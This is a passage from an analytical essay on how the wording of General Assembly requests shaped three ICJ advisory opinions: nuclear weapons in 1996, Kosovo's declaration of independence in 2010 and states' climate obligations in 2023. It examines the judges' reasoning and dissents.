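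Britain argued that some nuclear attacks could satisfy these principles, such as a low-yield weapon used against warships on the high seas or troops in a thinly populated area. The Court was not persuaded, saying at paragraph 94 that no state defending such uses had specified the precise circumstances that would justify them, or shown that a limited attack would not escalate. At paragraph 95 it also did not accept the opposite view, that humanitarian law forbids every use. It called the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with humanitarian law, but said it lacked a sufficient basis to conclude "with certainty" that such use would break the law "in any circumstance".

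The phrase "in any circumstance" did affect the result. To answer "no", as the sponsors wanted, the Court had to be sure that every conceivable use was unlawful, including uses that nobody had described in detail. The closest it could get was to say, in point E, that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" be unlawful. Without that phrase in the question, the Court could more easily have stated the general rule and stopped. It would probably still have had to address exceptions, because the nuclear powers had argued for them, but it would not have had to rule them all out.

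The Court left open a different exception from Britain's. In paragraph 96, it refers to every state's right to survival, and thus to self-defence; the policy of deterrence; and the conditions nuclear powers had attached to their promises. In paragraph 97, it then says that it cannot reach a definitive conclusion about extreme self-defence.

The dissenters disagreed about whether this issue was part of the question. Shahabuddeen thought it was the main part, because if nuclear weapons could ever be lawful, it would be in extreme self-defence, which was broadly what the nuclear powers claimed. In his view, leaving the issue open left the substance of the question unanswered. Koroma complained that the Assembly had asked about the use of nuclear weapons, not about the survival of the state. But he also said the Court should have decided whether their use was lawful "under any circumstance",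 including when a state's survival was at stake, and he thought it never was. His objection was therefore to how the Court had framed the issue, not to its considering such a case.

Higgins (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins*, went further and said that the Court was declining to answer a question that nobody had put to it. The phrase "any circumstance" obviously includes self-defence, but her objection, explained at paragraphs 27 to 29, was more specific. The Court had already said that a lawful use must respect both the Charter and humanitarian law, so it had no reason to be unsure about a use that met both conditions. Its doubt could therefore only concern whether extreme self-defence might excuse a use that broke humanitarian law. No nuclear power had claimed this, and all of them had accepted that humanitarian law bound them. On this reading, the Court, in looking for exceptions,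 went beyond anything that the states had argued or the Assembly had asked.

Higgins also thought the Court had skipped the task "at the heart of the question", which was to apply humanitarian law systematically to nuclear weapons. She wanted it to explain, for example, how much unintended harm to civilians a military gain can justify, and whether any target could justify the harm that a nuclear weapon would do. Without that analysis, she wrote, the word "generally" could refer to the number of cases, to types of weapon or to exceptions in the law. Fleischhauer voted for every point but conceded in *Separate Opinion of Judge Fleischhauer* (1996) that they gave no complete and clear-cut answer.

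The vote on point E makes the Court look more divided about the general rule than it was, because the judges had to vote on both sentences together. Shahabuddeen and Koroma voted against the point because of its second sentence. They agreed with the first, except that they found the word "generally" too weak. Together with the seven judges in favour, that makes at least nine of fourteen who thought that using nuclear weapons would generally or always be unlawful.

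### "Threat"

The Court interpreted "threat" using the UN Charter. Article 2(4) prohibits both the threat and the use of force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack. Under paragraph 47 of the opinion, if using force in a given case would be illegal, threatening to use it is illegal too. For example, a state may not threaten war to take territory or to make another state change its politics, but it may declare that it is ready to defend itself if the defence would be lawful. The Court noted that no state had disagreed with this rule, whether or not it supported deterrence. Under paragraph 78, a state also may not threaten an attack that humanitarian law would forbid.

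Some states had argued that possessing nuclear weapons was itself an unlawful threat. At paragraph 48, the Court accepted that possession can suggest that a state is prepared to use the weapons, and that deterrence only works if the intention to use them is credible. But it applied the same rule as before. Deterrence is an unlawful threat if the planned use would be directed against another state's territory or independence, or against the purposes of the United Nations. A plan for defence would also be unlawful if carrying it out would inevitably be unnecessary or disproportionate. Possession alone does not establish any of these conditions. Oda had suspected that the word "threat" might be used to outlaw the weapons themselves, but the Court did not use it that way.

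Point C turns these paragraphs into a formal finding, and every judge voted for it, perhaps because it is close to a truism. Shahabuddeen thought it was also badly drafted. Under its wording, a threat or use of force is unlawful if it is contrary to Article 2(4) "and" fails to meet all the requirements of Article 51. This might suggest that aggression could become lawful by meeting some of the conditions for self-defence. He pointed out that aggression is illegal even if the aggressor uses antiquated rifles and respects humanitarian law.

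Under this rule, the legality of a threat depends on the legality of the use, so adding "threat" to the question could not produce a separate ruling on deterrence. The Court could not decide whether a state may use nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake, and therefore point E also leaves undecided whether a state may threaten to use them in that situation. In paragraph 67, the Court said that it did not intend to pronounce on the policy of deterrence.

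The word "threat" may even have hurt the sponsors, though the case for this is weak. A finding that all nuclear threats were illegal would have condemned the defence policy of the nuclear powers and of the allies who relied on their protection, and judges may have hesitated for that reason. But deterrence entered the reasoning mainly as evidence about custom. Many states had openly relied on it for decades, and this was the Court's main reason for finding, at paragraph 73, that no customary ban on use had emerged. That evidence would have been just as relevant to a question about use alone.

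### What the Court left out

A question about any circumstance should cover a government's use of nuclear weapons inside its own borders, perhaps in a civil war. In paragraph 50, the Court accepted that the wording could in principle extend that far. But none of the participating states had discussed such use, and the Court found that it was "not called upon to deal with" it.

The Court was equally brief about reprisals, which are acts that would normally be illegal but that a state commits in response to an enemy's illegal act. Some states had raised the subject, claiming that nuclear reprisals would be lawful, but at paragraph 46 the Court said only that it did not have to rule on reprisals during a war and that any right to carry them out would be subject to proportionality. Guillaume listed reprisals among the matters that the opinion treated too quickly, along with environmental law,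 humanitarian law and neutrality. Shahabuddeen did not examine reprisals either, explaining that if they were lawful at all, aggressors could use them as well as defenders, so they would not help to decide what self-defence allows.

The Court also declined to say whether the principles of humanitarian law are *jus cogens*, the highest rank of international rules, from which states cannot depart even by agreement. This time it relied on the wording of the question, explaining at paragraph 83 that the Assembly had asked whether the rules apply to nuclear weapons and what follows for their legality, but not about the character of the rules.

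These omissions do not reflect a consistent reading of the question. The Court read it strictly when it declined to discuss *jus cogens*, and less broadly than the words allow when it left out domestic use and reprisals. But it read "in any circumstance" very broadly when it looked for exceptions to illegality. The states' choice of arguments seems to have mattered about as much as the Assembly's wording.

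### The duty to negotiate disarmament

At paragraph 98 the Court turned to a "further aspect of the question before it, seen in a broader context". It said that international law would suffer as long as states disagreed about the legal status of such deadly weapons, and that complete nuclear disarmament seemed the best way to end the disagreement. It then looked at Article VI of the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in which the parties undertake to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

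The Court held at paragraph 99 that Article VI requires states not just to hold talks but "to achieve a precise result", namely nuclear disarmament in all its aspects. It said at paragraph 100 that this obligation formally concerns the 182 states that were then parties to the treaty. The Court was less careful in point F, where it said that the obligation exists without saying whom it binds.

As Shahabuddeen pointed out, the Assembly had not asked about the legal effect of Article VI, though it could have done so separately. He still voted for point F as a general proposition. The Assembly came closest to raising the subject in the preamble, where it called the complete elimination of nuclear weapons the only guarantee against nuclear war and noted concerns about slow progress under the treaty.

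In the Alexandria case the Court had reached its list of duties by replacing the question. In 1996 it kept the original question, which asked only about legality, but ended its answer with a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament. The judges split evenly over extreme self-defence but were unanimous about this duty, which the Marshall Islands later invoked when it sued nuclear-armed states.

### Whether "prohibited" would have changed the result

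If the Assembly had accepted the critics' word and changed nothing else, it would have asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is "in any circumstance prohibited". In English, this means whether the law prohibits it in at least one circumstance. The answer is obviously yes, because the law prohibits a nuclear attack to seize a neighbour's territory, as every judge agreed in point C. The sponsors would have received a "yes" that did not affect the nuclear powers' policies.

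To find out what they wanted to know, the drafters would have had to ask whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was "prohibited in all circumstances". Paragraph 95 of the opinion shows how the Court would have answered, since it says there that it could not conclude with certainty that every use would be illegal. Point A would have served no purpose, and the Court would probably have left it out. The answer would naturally have opened with point B. Points C, D and F would have been the same whether the question said "permitted" or "prohibited", and the majority would have had the same doubts about extreme self-defence.

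The change might have affected how the Court dealt with those doubts. Shahabuddeen argued that the Court should not have left a gap in its answer, because a court that finds no rule must fall back on a presumption. If states may do whatever the law does not prohibit, which is the *Lotus* presumption, the use is lawful when the court finds no prohibition, but if states need authorisation, the use is unlawful when the court finds no authorisation. The word "prohibited" would have pointed the Court towards *Lotus*, and so towards legality in the one case it left open, while "permitted" pointed towards illegality.

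The majority used neither presumption. In point E, the Court said it could not conclude whether such a use would be "lawful or unlawful". Bedjaoui, whose vote carried the point, insisted that this inability "cannot in any manner be interpreted as having opened the door" to legality (quoted in IPPNW, 2023). Since the Court did not let the word "permitted" make the weapons illegal, it probably would not have let "prohibited" make them legal. "Prohibited" would have given the nuclear powers a better argument that silence in the law favoured them, and with the judges tied at seven votes each, we cannot rule out that it would have changed a vote. But the sponsors would still have needed the Court to be certain about every possible use, which was their main difficulty.

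## The 2008 question on Kosovo's declaration of independence

On 8 October 2008 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether "the unilateral declaration of independence by the Provisional Institutions of Self-Government of Kosovo" was "in accordance with international law". Like the nuclear weapons requests, this question was about legality, but it concerned a single act. The Court answered on 22 July 2010 that the declaration "did not violate international law". It did not decide whether Kosovo had become a state, whether its people had a right to leave Serbia, or whether other governments could lawfully recognise it.

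In its answer, the Court changed the question's "in accordance with" to "did not violate" and left out the institutions to which the Assembly had attributed the declaration. That omission removed the best legal argument against the declaration.

### Kosovo under United Nations administration

In 1999 Kosovo, where most people are Albanian, was a province of Serbia, which was then part of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. On 10 June 1999, after NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, the Security Council adopted resolution 1244, which put Kosovo under a United Nations mission (UNMIK) until the two sides reached a political settlement. The Council reaffirmed Yugoslavia's sovereignty and territorial integrity in the preamble, but in practice the head of the mission, the Special Representative of the Secretary-General, held all legislative and executive power there.

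In May 2001 the Special Representative issued a Constitutional Framework, which gave Kosovo an elected Assembly, a president and a government, together called the Provisional Institutions of Self-Government. They could pass local laws, but the Special Representative supervised them, could annul their acts, and alone conducted foreign relations.

Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, began leading talks on Kosovo's final status in November 2005. He reported in March 2007 that independence, with international supervision at first, was the only workable option. The Security Council never endorsed his plan, and a further round of talks failed. On 17 February 2008, the members of the Assembly of Kosovo, the president and the prime minister signed a declaration of independence at a special session of the Assembly. By October, 48 states had recognised Kosovo, including 22 of the 27 members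 of the European Union.

### Serbia's draft

Serbia was the only sponsor of the request. On 15 August 2008, its foreign minister, Vuk Jeremić, wrote to the Secretary-General asking to add the matter to the General Assembly's agenda, where Kosovo's status had not previously appeared. The title he proposed, in the United Nations' *Request for the inclusion of a supplementary item in the agenda* (2008), mentions "the unilateral declaration of independence of Kosovo" but not who made it. Serbia's draft resolution, which the International Court of Justice's *Introductory Note* dates to 23 September, had the same title, but its question attributed the declaration to the Provisional Institutions. The Assembly adopted both, so the title of its *Request for an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2008) is broader than the question.

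Serbia had intended to name the institutions from the start. The memorandum attached to its August letter, quoted in *Declaration of Judge Tomka, Vice President* (Tomka, 2010), opens by stating that the Provisional Institutions declared independence. Serbia's president, Boris Tadić, also included the full question in a letter to every member state, according to Tanjug's *Tadic asks UN members to support Serbia's initiative*.

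Jeremić did not tell the Assembly why Serbia had named the Provisional Institutions in the question. The likely reason is that their limited powers did not include declaring independence. If the declaration was theirs, Serbia only had to show that they had exceeded the powers the United Nations gave them. Showing that international law forbids every province to declare independence would have been much harder.

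Britain noticed this before the vote. Its ambassador circulated a list of issues along with the United Nations' *Letter dated 1 October 2008 from the Permanent Representative* (2008). In a passage that Tomka quotes, he contrasted the title with the question and asked whether Serbia wanted to focus on "a narrower question about the competence" of the institutions and, if so, how that question related to Kosovo's status. Jeremić did not address this in the debate a week later, saying only that the question was "amply clear".

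### Why the text was so short

The UN General Assembly's *22nd plenary meeting* (2008) records that the debate and the vote together took less than two hours. Jeremić described the request as "a simple, basic question" and the draft as "the lowest common denominator" of states' positions. He urged delegates not to change or add anything, saying the Court would know what to do without "special directives".

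His main reason was probably that he needed votes. The United Nations' *Press conference on Serbia's intentions vis-à-vis International Court of Justice* (2008) reports that in August he was optimistic that both supporters and opponents of Kosovo's independence would back the request. Costa Rica, Norway and Iceland had recognised Kosovo and still voted for the resolution, but they could hardly have voted for a text that treated Kosovo as part of Serbia. Panama had not yet decided whether to recognise Kosovo and could vote in favour without committing itself.

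Critics of the request suspected other motives. Britain said that Serbia wanted to slow down recognition, and almost any pending question would serve that purpose. Albania complained that Serbia had deliberately reduced a complex issue to its legal side and detached it from its causes, including the flight of a million Kosovo Albanians nine years earlier. Canada wanted the resolution to describe the "unique circumstances" of the case. Judge Bennouna thought Serbia had gone to the Assembly because it had no other way left to challenge the declaration (*Dissenting opinion of Judge Bennouna*, 2010). These explanations are compatible, since a government that hoped to delay recognition would also want a question that attracted votes.

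The Assembly adopted the resolution by 77 votes to 6, with 74 abstentions. The United States voted against it. Britain, France and Germany abstained, while Russia, China and India voted in favour. The United Nations' *Press conference by Foreign Minister of Serbia* (2008) reports that Jeremić called the result a victory for Serbia and for international law. The British ambassador pointed out that more states had withheld support than given it.

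Several delegations, including those of Finland and Canada, wanted Kosovo to be able to put its case to the Court, but the resolution made no provision for this. Nine days after the vote, the Court invited the declaration's "authors" to submit written contributions on the same timetable as states, and they later spoke at the hearings. The Court did not have to say at that stage who the authors were or in what capacity they had acted.

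### What the Assembly had not asked

In paragraph 51 of its opinion, the International Court of Justice called the question "narrow and specific" and noted that the General Assembly had not asked whether Kosovo was a state, whether other states' recognition of it was valid, or what legal consequences the declaration had. The Court observed that when United Nations bodies want to know the legal consequences of an act, they ask for them explicitly. The Security Council had done so over South Africa's presence in Namibia, and the General Assembly over Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory. The Court therefore saw no reason to reformulate the scope of the question.

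This reading fits both the debate and the text. Britain had told the Assembly that an advisory opinion could not in itself determine Kosovo's status, and Jeremić had never claimed that it would. Even Bennouna, who dissented, agreed that Kosovo's self-determination and independence were outside the request.

The Court had been less deferential in the 1980 Alexandria case, where it replaced a narrow question with a broader one. It could support that change by citing the requesting body's debates and preamble. Governments cared more about Kosovo's status than about the declaration's legality. But the 2008 resolution mentioned only differing reactions to the declaration's compatibility with the international legal order, and delegates had barely discussed the question. Serbia had discouraged discussion and amendments, which left little evidence for arguing that the Assembly meant to ask a broader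 question.

The Court still had to decide what it means to examine a declaration of independence. Bennouna argued that it had to consider the declaration's content, its scope and the circumstances of its adoption, rather than treat it as a purely formal act. The majority mostly kept the declaration separate from the secession it announced. In theory, the declaration could be lawful even if Kosovo never became a state, or unlawful even if it did.

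### "In accordance with"

The Court next held, at paragraph 56, that the declaration was in accordance with international law unless international law prohibited it. The Court did not have to find a rule that gave Kosovo a right to declare independence, because an act can be consistent with the law "without necessarily constituting the exercise of a right". The Court said the Assembly had asked only whether the declaration violated international law.

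To support this reading, the Court compared the General Assembly's request with the one that led to the Supreme Court of Canada's 1998 opinion on Quebec, which many states in the Kosovo proceedings relied on. The Canadian government had asked whether international law gave Quebec's institutions "the right to effect the secession" of the province unilaterally, and whether a right to self-determination would give them that power. It had therefore asked about a positive entitlement and about secession itself, while the General Assembly had asked about neither.

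The Supreme Court of Canada found that international law neither specifically grants parts of a sovereign state the right to secede unilaterally nor expressly denies it. On that view of the law, a single court could truthfully tell Canada that Quebec had no right to secede and tell the Assembly that Kosovo's declaration broke no rule. Where the law neither grants a right nor imposes a ban, a government that wants a negative answer should ask whether there is a right. Serbia wanted a negative answer, but its wording let the Court look only for a ban.

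Asking about a right would still have been risky for Serbia. Some participants argued that international law gives a people the right to leave a state that has severely oppressed it, known as "remedial secession". Others denied that this right exists. If the Court had accepted it, the events of 1999 would have made Kosovo a strong candidate. Faced with a question like Canada's, the Court might have given Serbia a clear "no", or it might have ruled for the first time in favour of a right to secede outside decolonisation.

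The Court looked for a prohibition on declaring independence and found none in general international law. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 22 July 2010* (2010) sets out its reasoning (paragraphs 79 to 84). From the eighteenth century to the early twentieth, many territories declared independence despite strong opposition from the states they were leaving. Not all of them became new states, but the practice of states as a whole did not suggest that they considered the declarations themselves illegal. In the later twentieth century, international law came to recognise a right to independence for colonies and for peoples under foreign domination. Territories outside these groups also declared independence, and the Court saw no sign that states had developed a rule against their doing so.

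Some participants thought that the principle of territorial integrity implied a ban on such declarations. The Court replied that this principle, which appears in Article 2(4) of the Charter, applies only between states, and so did not stop people inside Serbia from declaring independence. Judge Koroma dissented, as he had in both nuclear weapons cases. He thought that respect for territorial integrity includes a duty to respect a state's existing boundaries, and that the declaration breached this duty.

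The Court also had to explain why, if unilateral declarations of independence were generally lawful, the Security Council had condemned several of them, including those of Southern Rhodesia and northern Cyprus. It said those declarations were illegal because they were connected with unlawful force or other very serious violations of international law, not because they were unilateral. The Council had never made such a finding about Kosovo. The Court therefore did not declare all declarations of independence lawful, though people who quote the opinion often leave out the exception for declarations connected with such violations.

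In paragraph 83, the Court declined to decide whether a right to remedial secession exists. It said that debate concerns a right to separate from a state, which the General Assembly had not asked about.

### Simma's objection

Judge Simma voted for the Court's answer but thought that the Court had reached it by misreading the question. In *Declaration of Judge Simma* (2010), he argued that the Assembly's wording was neutral and that the Assembly could easily have asked only about a prohibition if it had wanted to. In his view, to decide whether the declaration was "in accordance with" the law, the Court should have examined rules that permit declarations as well as rules that forbid them. He was not persuaded by the contrast with Quebec, which shows that the Assembly did not ask only about a right but leaves open whether it asked only about a prohibition.

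Simma also thought that the Court had made its answer less useful. The declaration's signatories had invoked the will of their people, and they and several states had argued before the Court that Kosovo had a right to self-determination. The Court set these arguments aside without saying whether they were right. Simma complained that under the Court's method, even a clearly recognised right to declare independence would not have changed the answer.

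Simma traced this to the *Lotus* presumption, which he considered outdated. The Court's test does not distinguish between acts that international law merely tolerates, permits or even favours. The law might also be deliberately silent. Simma distinguished such silence, which a court can be sure of, from the uncertainty that stops a court from reaching a conclusion, as happened over extreme self-defence in 1996.

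The Court's reading of the phrase is nonetheless natural. If a lease does not mention pets, a tenant who keeps a cat complies with the lease, although the lease gives no right to keep one. Simma is more persuasive about what the majority failed to explain. The *Lotus* presumption protects the independence of states, and the people who signed the declaration were not yet acting for an established state. International law has relatively few rules for such people. The absence of a prohibition may therefore mean only that international law had little to do with their declaration, and most readers would not understand "in accordance with international law" that way.

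### Who declared independence

The Court would not accept the Assembly's statement that the Provisional Institutions had made the declaration. It said at paragraph 52 that who made the declaration could affect whether it was lawful, so it could not treat the Assembly as having settled the matter.

This argument is strong because, without such a rule, a majority in a political body could decide a legal dispute by writing a convenient fact into the question. In the 1982 case, a precedent of sorts, the Court found that the question misdescribed the Administrative Tribunal's decision.

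The Court added that the Assembly had not meant to restrict it. At paragraph 53 it noted that the resolution's title did not mention the authors, and that no delegate had discussed their identity, or the mismatch between the title and the question, during the debate. Bennouna was unconvinced, arguing that the delegates might have said nothing because the authors' identity was obvious to them, and that the Court's task was to answer the question rather than the title. The Court was right about the debate, but Britain had pointed out the mismatch in writing a week earlier.

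The Court then examined the evidence at paragraphs 102 to 109. It accepted that the president of the Assembly of Kosovo and the prime minister had referred to the Assembly and to the Constitutional Framework when they opened the session, but it gave more weight to the signatories' aims. In the declaration, they referred to the failure of the talks and announced an independent, sovereign state. This could not take effect within an interim system under United Nations control, and in the Court's view the signatories did not intend it to. They also accepted international obligations on Kosovo's behalf, though under the Framework only the Special Representative could conduct foreign relations.

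The declaration's form also suggested that it was not an act of the Assembly. It began "We, the democratically-elected leaders of our people", whereas the Assembly's ordinary acts used the third person. The president of Kosovo signed it without being a member of the Assembly, and nobody sent it to the Special Representative for publication in the official gazette. The Special Representative took no action, although he had a duty to act when the Assembly exceeded its powers. The Court inferred that he did not regard the declaration as an act of the Provisional Institutions. It concluded that the authors had acted together as representatives of the people of Kosovo, "outside the framework of the interim administration".

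Tomka called this conclusion "a post hoc intellectual construct" and cited several pieces of evidence against it. The prime minister, Hashim Thaçi, had told the session that it was meeting in accordance with the Constitutional Framework. The president of the Assembly announced the result as a vote by its members, then invited them to sign in that capacity. The Court had said that the original Albanian text never referred to the declaration as the Assembly's work. Tomka called this "plainly incorrect", because the signatures on the original appear under a heading identifying the signatories as deputies of the Assembly. The Secretary-General told the Security Council the next day that the Assembly had adopted the declaration. In the General Assembly, Britain and France also attributed it to Kosovo's Assembly, and the United States attributed it to the Provisional Institutions.

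Tomka also doubted the Court's interpretation of the Special Representative's silence. Special Representatives had annulled acts of the Provisional Institutions in 2002, 2003 and 2005 for exceeding the institutions' powers, which had not changed by 2008. The silence may show that the Special Representative thought someone else had made the declaration, or equally that annulling it had become politically impossible, with the permanent members of the Security Council openly divided.

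Tomka seems to have the stronger argument about how the signatories described themselves. The Court's view of their purpose is still plausible, because people who declare independence usually mean to leave the legal order that gave them their offices. But the Court's test is awkward, because the further an institution goes beyond its powers, the easier it becomes to say that it was not acting as that institution and so did not exceed its powers. Koroma feared that dissident groups would learn to escape international law by choosing their words carefully.

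The Court was also not entirely consistent. It treated the declaration as separate from the creation of a state when it declined to discuss secession, but it relied heavily on the authors' aim of creating a state when it identified them.

### If the Court had accepted the named author

The Court concluded that the declaration did not violate general international law, resolution 1244 or the Constitutional Framework, as Muharremi sets out in *A Note on the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Kosovo*. If the Court had accepted that the Provisional Institutions issued the declaration, this would have affected each of the three findings differently.

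The finding on general international law would have stood. The Court had found no general rule against declarations of independence, and its reasoning did not depend on who made them.

It is less certain that the Court would still have found no breach of resolution 1244 if it had concluded that the Provisional Institutions issued the declaration. The Court gave two reasons for its finding. First, the resolution set up an interim administration and left Kosovo's final status open, so it dealt with a different matter from the declaration. This reason would have applied whoever issued the declaration. Second, the Court thought the Security Council had addressed the resolution's obligations mainly to member states and United Nations bodies. Earlier resolutions had made demands on the Kosovo Albanian leadership by name, but resolution 1244 had not. This second reason would have been weaker for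 the Provisional Institutions, because they owed their existence to the resolution and the Framework required them to act consistently with it.

The main difficulty would have been the Constitutional Framework. The Court had already held that the Framework derived its force from resolution 1244, and therefore from the Charter, and that it was part of the international law relevant to the question. It then found that the declaration did not breach the Framework because its authors were not the Provisional Institutions and so were not bound by the Framework. The Court gave no other reason of comparable weight. If the Provisional Institutions had been the authors, the Framework would have applied to them, and it gave them no power over foreign relations or Kosovo's final status. By the Court's reasoning, they would have broken international law, and the answer to the Assembly's question would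 have been "no".

The Court could have tried to avoid that answer. It might have held that an act beyond the institutions' powers was invalid under local law without violating international law, since it had observed that the Framework functioned as local law in Kosovo and regulated matters usually covered by a state's domestic law. But this would have been hard to reconcile with its decision to count the Framework as international law for the purposes of the question. It might instead have treated the Special Representative's silence as consent, though failing to annul an act is not the same as authorising it, and nothing in the resolution allowed him to decide Kosovo's final status alone. A negative answer therefore seems the most likely outcome, and Tomka was probably right to call the majority's adjustment of the question "outcome-determinative".

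Such an answer would have given Serbia less than it appeared to. The Court would have found that local institutions had exceeded the powers the United Nations had given them, but it would not have ruled on whether Kosovo was a state or whether recognition was lawful, because the General Assembly had not asked about either. Kosovo's supporters would have pointed out, as Britain did in the debate, that many United Nations members became independent in controversial circumstances. The same politicians might have met again, without the name or procedures of the Assembly of Kosovo, and issued a new declaration. But few people read the reasoning of an advisory opinion, so a finding that Kosovo's declaration was not in accordance with international law would have helped Serbia persuade undecided governments not to recognise Kosovo.

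### The dissents

The judges agreed unanimously that the Court had jurisdiction. They voted 9 to 5 to answer the question, and 10 to 4 that the declaration had not violated international law. Judges Tomka, Koroma, Bennouna and Skotnikov voted against both points. Judge Keith also voted against answering the question, but once the majority had decided to answer it, he agreed with the answer.

The closer vote concerned the Assembly's role. Bennouna noted that the Assembly had never before requested an opinion on a question not already on its agenda. The Security Council was responsible for Kosovo, and all the main parties had told the Court that the opinion would not change their positions. He thought a refusal would have discouraged "frivolous" requests in future. Tomka would have answered the question only if the Council had asked it.

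Koroma accepted that the Court may reformulate a request, but not that it may substitute its own question. He argued that the majority had changed the declaration's authors without openly changing the question, which no earlier Court had done. In the words of the Court's summary of his opinion, he called this "a kind of judicial sleight-of-hand". His claim about earlier cases is hard to reconcile with the Alexandria opinion, but there the Court announced its new question and explained why it had written it. In the Kosovo opinion, the Court said it had no reason to reformulate the scope of the question, and then answered a question about a different author.

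Bennouna distinguished the earlier cases differently. He thought the Court had completed or clarified questions in those cases, but had never changed one contrary to its purpose. In his view, the purpose here was to find out whether the declaration fell within the powers of the Provisional Institutions. If the Court found that someone else had made the declaration, he thought it should have declined to answer, because the Assembly had not asked about "a hundred or so persons" with no connection to the United Nations. Declining would have been more cautious, but it would have left the Assembly without an answer because of a disputed description in its own question, an outcome the Court has usually tried to avoid.

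The International Court of Justice also made this change in the name of the case. The title page of its *Request for Advisory Opinion* (2008) attributes the declaration to the Provisional Institutions, but the Court left them out of the opinion's title and wrote "in respect of Kosovo" instead.

The legal scholars Marcelo Kohen, who had represented Serbia at the hearings, and Katherine Del Mar criticised the Court for redefining who had issued the declaration and for its reading of resolution 1244. Jure Vidmar defended the narrow approach as faithful to the Assembly's question, since a question about a declaration is not a question about statehood. His defence is persuasive on paragraph 51, where the Court left out matters that nobody had put to it, but less so on who issued the declaration, because there the Court departed from the question's text. The Court's critics also differed on how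 broad its answer should be. Simma wanted it to consider whether Kosovo had a right to independence, whereas Bennouna wanted it to concentrate on the powers of the Provisional Institutions.

### How each side used the answer

Kosovo's government and its supporters said the opinion confirmed that independence was lawful. Serbia's government emphasised that the Court had not recognised a right to secede or said that Kosovo was a state. Serbia's summary was closer to the text, but the operative clause was easier to quote in support of Kosovo's.

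Serbia then asked the General Assembly for a political statement on unilateral secession, which the Court had not addressed. PILA's *ICJ rules Kosovo's declaration of independence lawful* (2010) reports that Serbia's first draft resolution after the opinion declared that "unilateral secession cannot be an acceptable way of resolving territorial issues". The draft also called on the parties to find a mutually acceptable solution through dialogue.

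The European Union persuaded Serbia to replace the draft. According to the United Nations, Serbia and all 27 EU member states submitted a joint text in September 2010, and Jeremić introduced it after objecting to the presence of Kosovo's representatives in the hall. The new text dropped the earlier draft's condemnation of secession. It acknowledged the Court's opinion and welcomed the European Union's offer to help with talks between the two sides. The Assembly adopted it without a vote.

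In the 2008 debate, the United States had warned that separatists elsewhere might use the wording of an opinion to support their own claims. In March 2014, Crimea's parliament cited the Kosovo opinion when it declared independence from Ukraine. Russia had voted for Serbia's request and had argued before the Court that Kosovo's declaration was illegal, but President Vladimir Putin now justified annexing Crimea by quoting the Court's finding that general international law contains no prohibition on declarations of independence. He did not mention the Court's explanation that a declaration can be illegal when connected with the unlawful use of force, although Russian troops had already taken control of Crimea.

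## The 2023 questions on states' climate obligations

On 29 March 2023, in resolution 77/276, the General Assembly put two questions to the International Court of Justice about the conduct of every state, both longer than Serbia's one-sentence question about a single act. The first, on obligations, concerned what states must do to protect the climate, and the second, on legal consequences, concerned what follows in law for states that have caused it significant harm. The Court answered both on 23 July 2025, and all fourteen judges who took part voted for every point. According to UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025*, this was the fifth of the Court's 29 advisory opinions to be unanimous.

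The Court's answer to the first question is detailed and demanding, while its answer to the second is general. One judge thought the Court had reached the second answer by rewriting the Assembly's question.

### What the Assembly asked

The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) contains the full resolution in paragraph 1. The two questions share an introduction, in which the Assembly asked the Court to have "particular regard" to ten items. Six are treaties: the United Nations Charter, the two main human rights covenants, the 1992 framework convention on climate change, the 2015 Paris Agreement and the Convention on the Law of the Sea. The other four are the duty of due diligence, the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the principle of preventing significant harm to the environment, and the duty to protect the marine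 environment.

In question (a), the Assembly asked what international law obliges states to do to protect the climate system and the rest of the environment from greenhouse gases that people emit. In question (b), it asked for the "legal consequences under these obligations" for states whose acts or omissions "have caused significant harm". It asked about these consequences with respect to states, "in particular, small island developing States", that are injured, specially affected or particularly vulnerable because of their geography and level of development, and with respect to peoples and individuals of present and future generations.

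Earlier requests had also asked about legal consequences, the wording whose absence the Court noted in the Kosovo case. In answering two of them, on Namibia in 1971 and the Wall in 2004, the Court set out concrete duties. It said South Africa had to leave Namibia, and Israel had to stop building its wall and make reparation. Both requests named a state and described what it was doing, but the climate request did neither.

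### How Vanuatu won adoption without a vote

The idea of seeking an opinion on climate change came from a group of Pacific law students in 2019, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026). Vanuatu took it up, announced in September 2021 that it would seek an opinion, and assembled partner states from several regions to draft the text and gather support. When the Assembly acted, 132 states were sponsoring the resolution, and nobody asked for a vote.

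In 1996 the Court treated the split vote on the nuclear weapons request as irrelevant. In 2025, at paragraph 47, it cited the consensus on the climate request as a sign of how much member states wanted an answer. One participant still objected that the Court would be making law if it replied. The Court repeated its statement from 1996 that it "states the existing law and does not legislate".

Large emitters will let a text pass only if it leaves a good deal out, and the adopted wording suggests what Vanuatu and its partners conceded or never pressed for. The resolution does not mention fossil fuels. Neither question contains the words "breach", "reparation" or "compensation". The preamble includes the principle that richer states and larger emitters should do more, which climate negotiators call common but differentiated responsibilities. It also complains that developed countries had missed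 their target of raising $100 billion a year. The questions include neither point. Because question (b) covers states "where they" have caused significant harm, a government could join the consensus without conceding that it was one of them.

Other phrases in the question helped its sponsors. Listing due diligence and prevention alongside the treaties invited the Court to apply customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the Paris Agreement. The references to human rights gave the Court a basis for discussing people as well as governments. In the preamble, the Assembly also mentioned states' conduct "over time" in activities that add to climate change, and Vanuatu relied heavily on this idea before the Court. It argued that a small number of states had produced most of the emissions, and that the Court could say whether conduct of that kind was unlawful in principle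 without judging any one of them. *In a general manner* (Papadaki, 2026) notes that the lawyers behind the question still insist that they calculated its purpose carefully.

### How the Court fixed the scope

The International Court of Justice said at paragraph 90 that it did not need to reformulate the questions. But participants disagreed about what the questions meant, so the Court went through them phrase by phrase.

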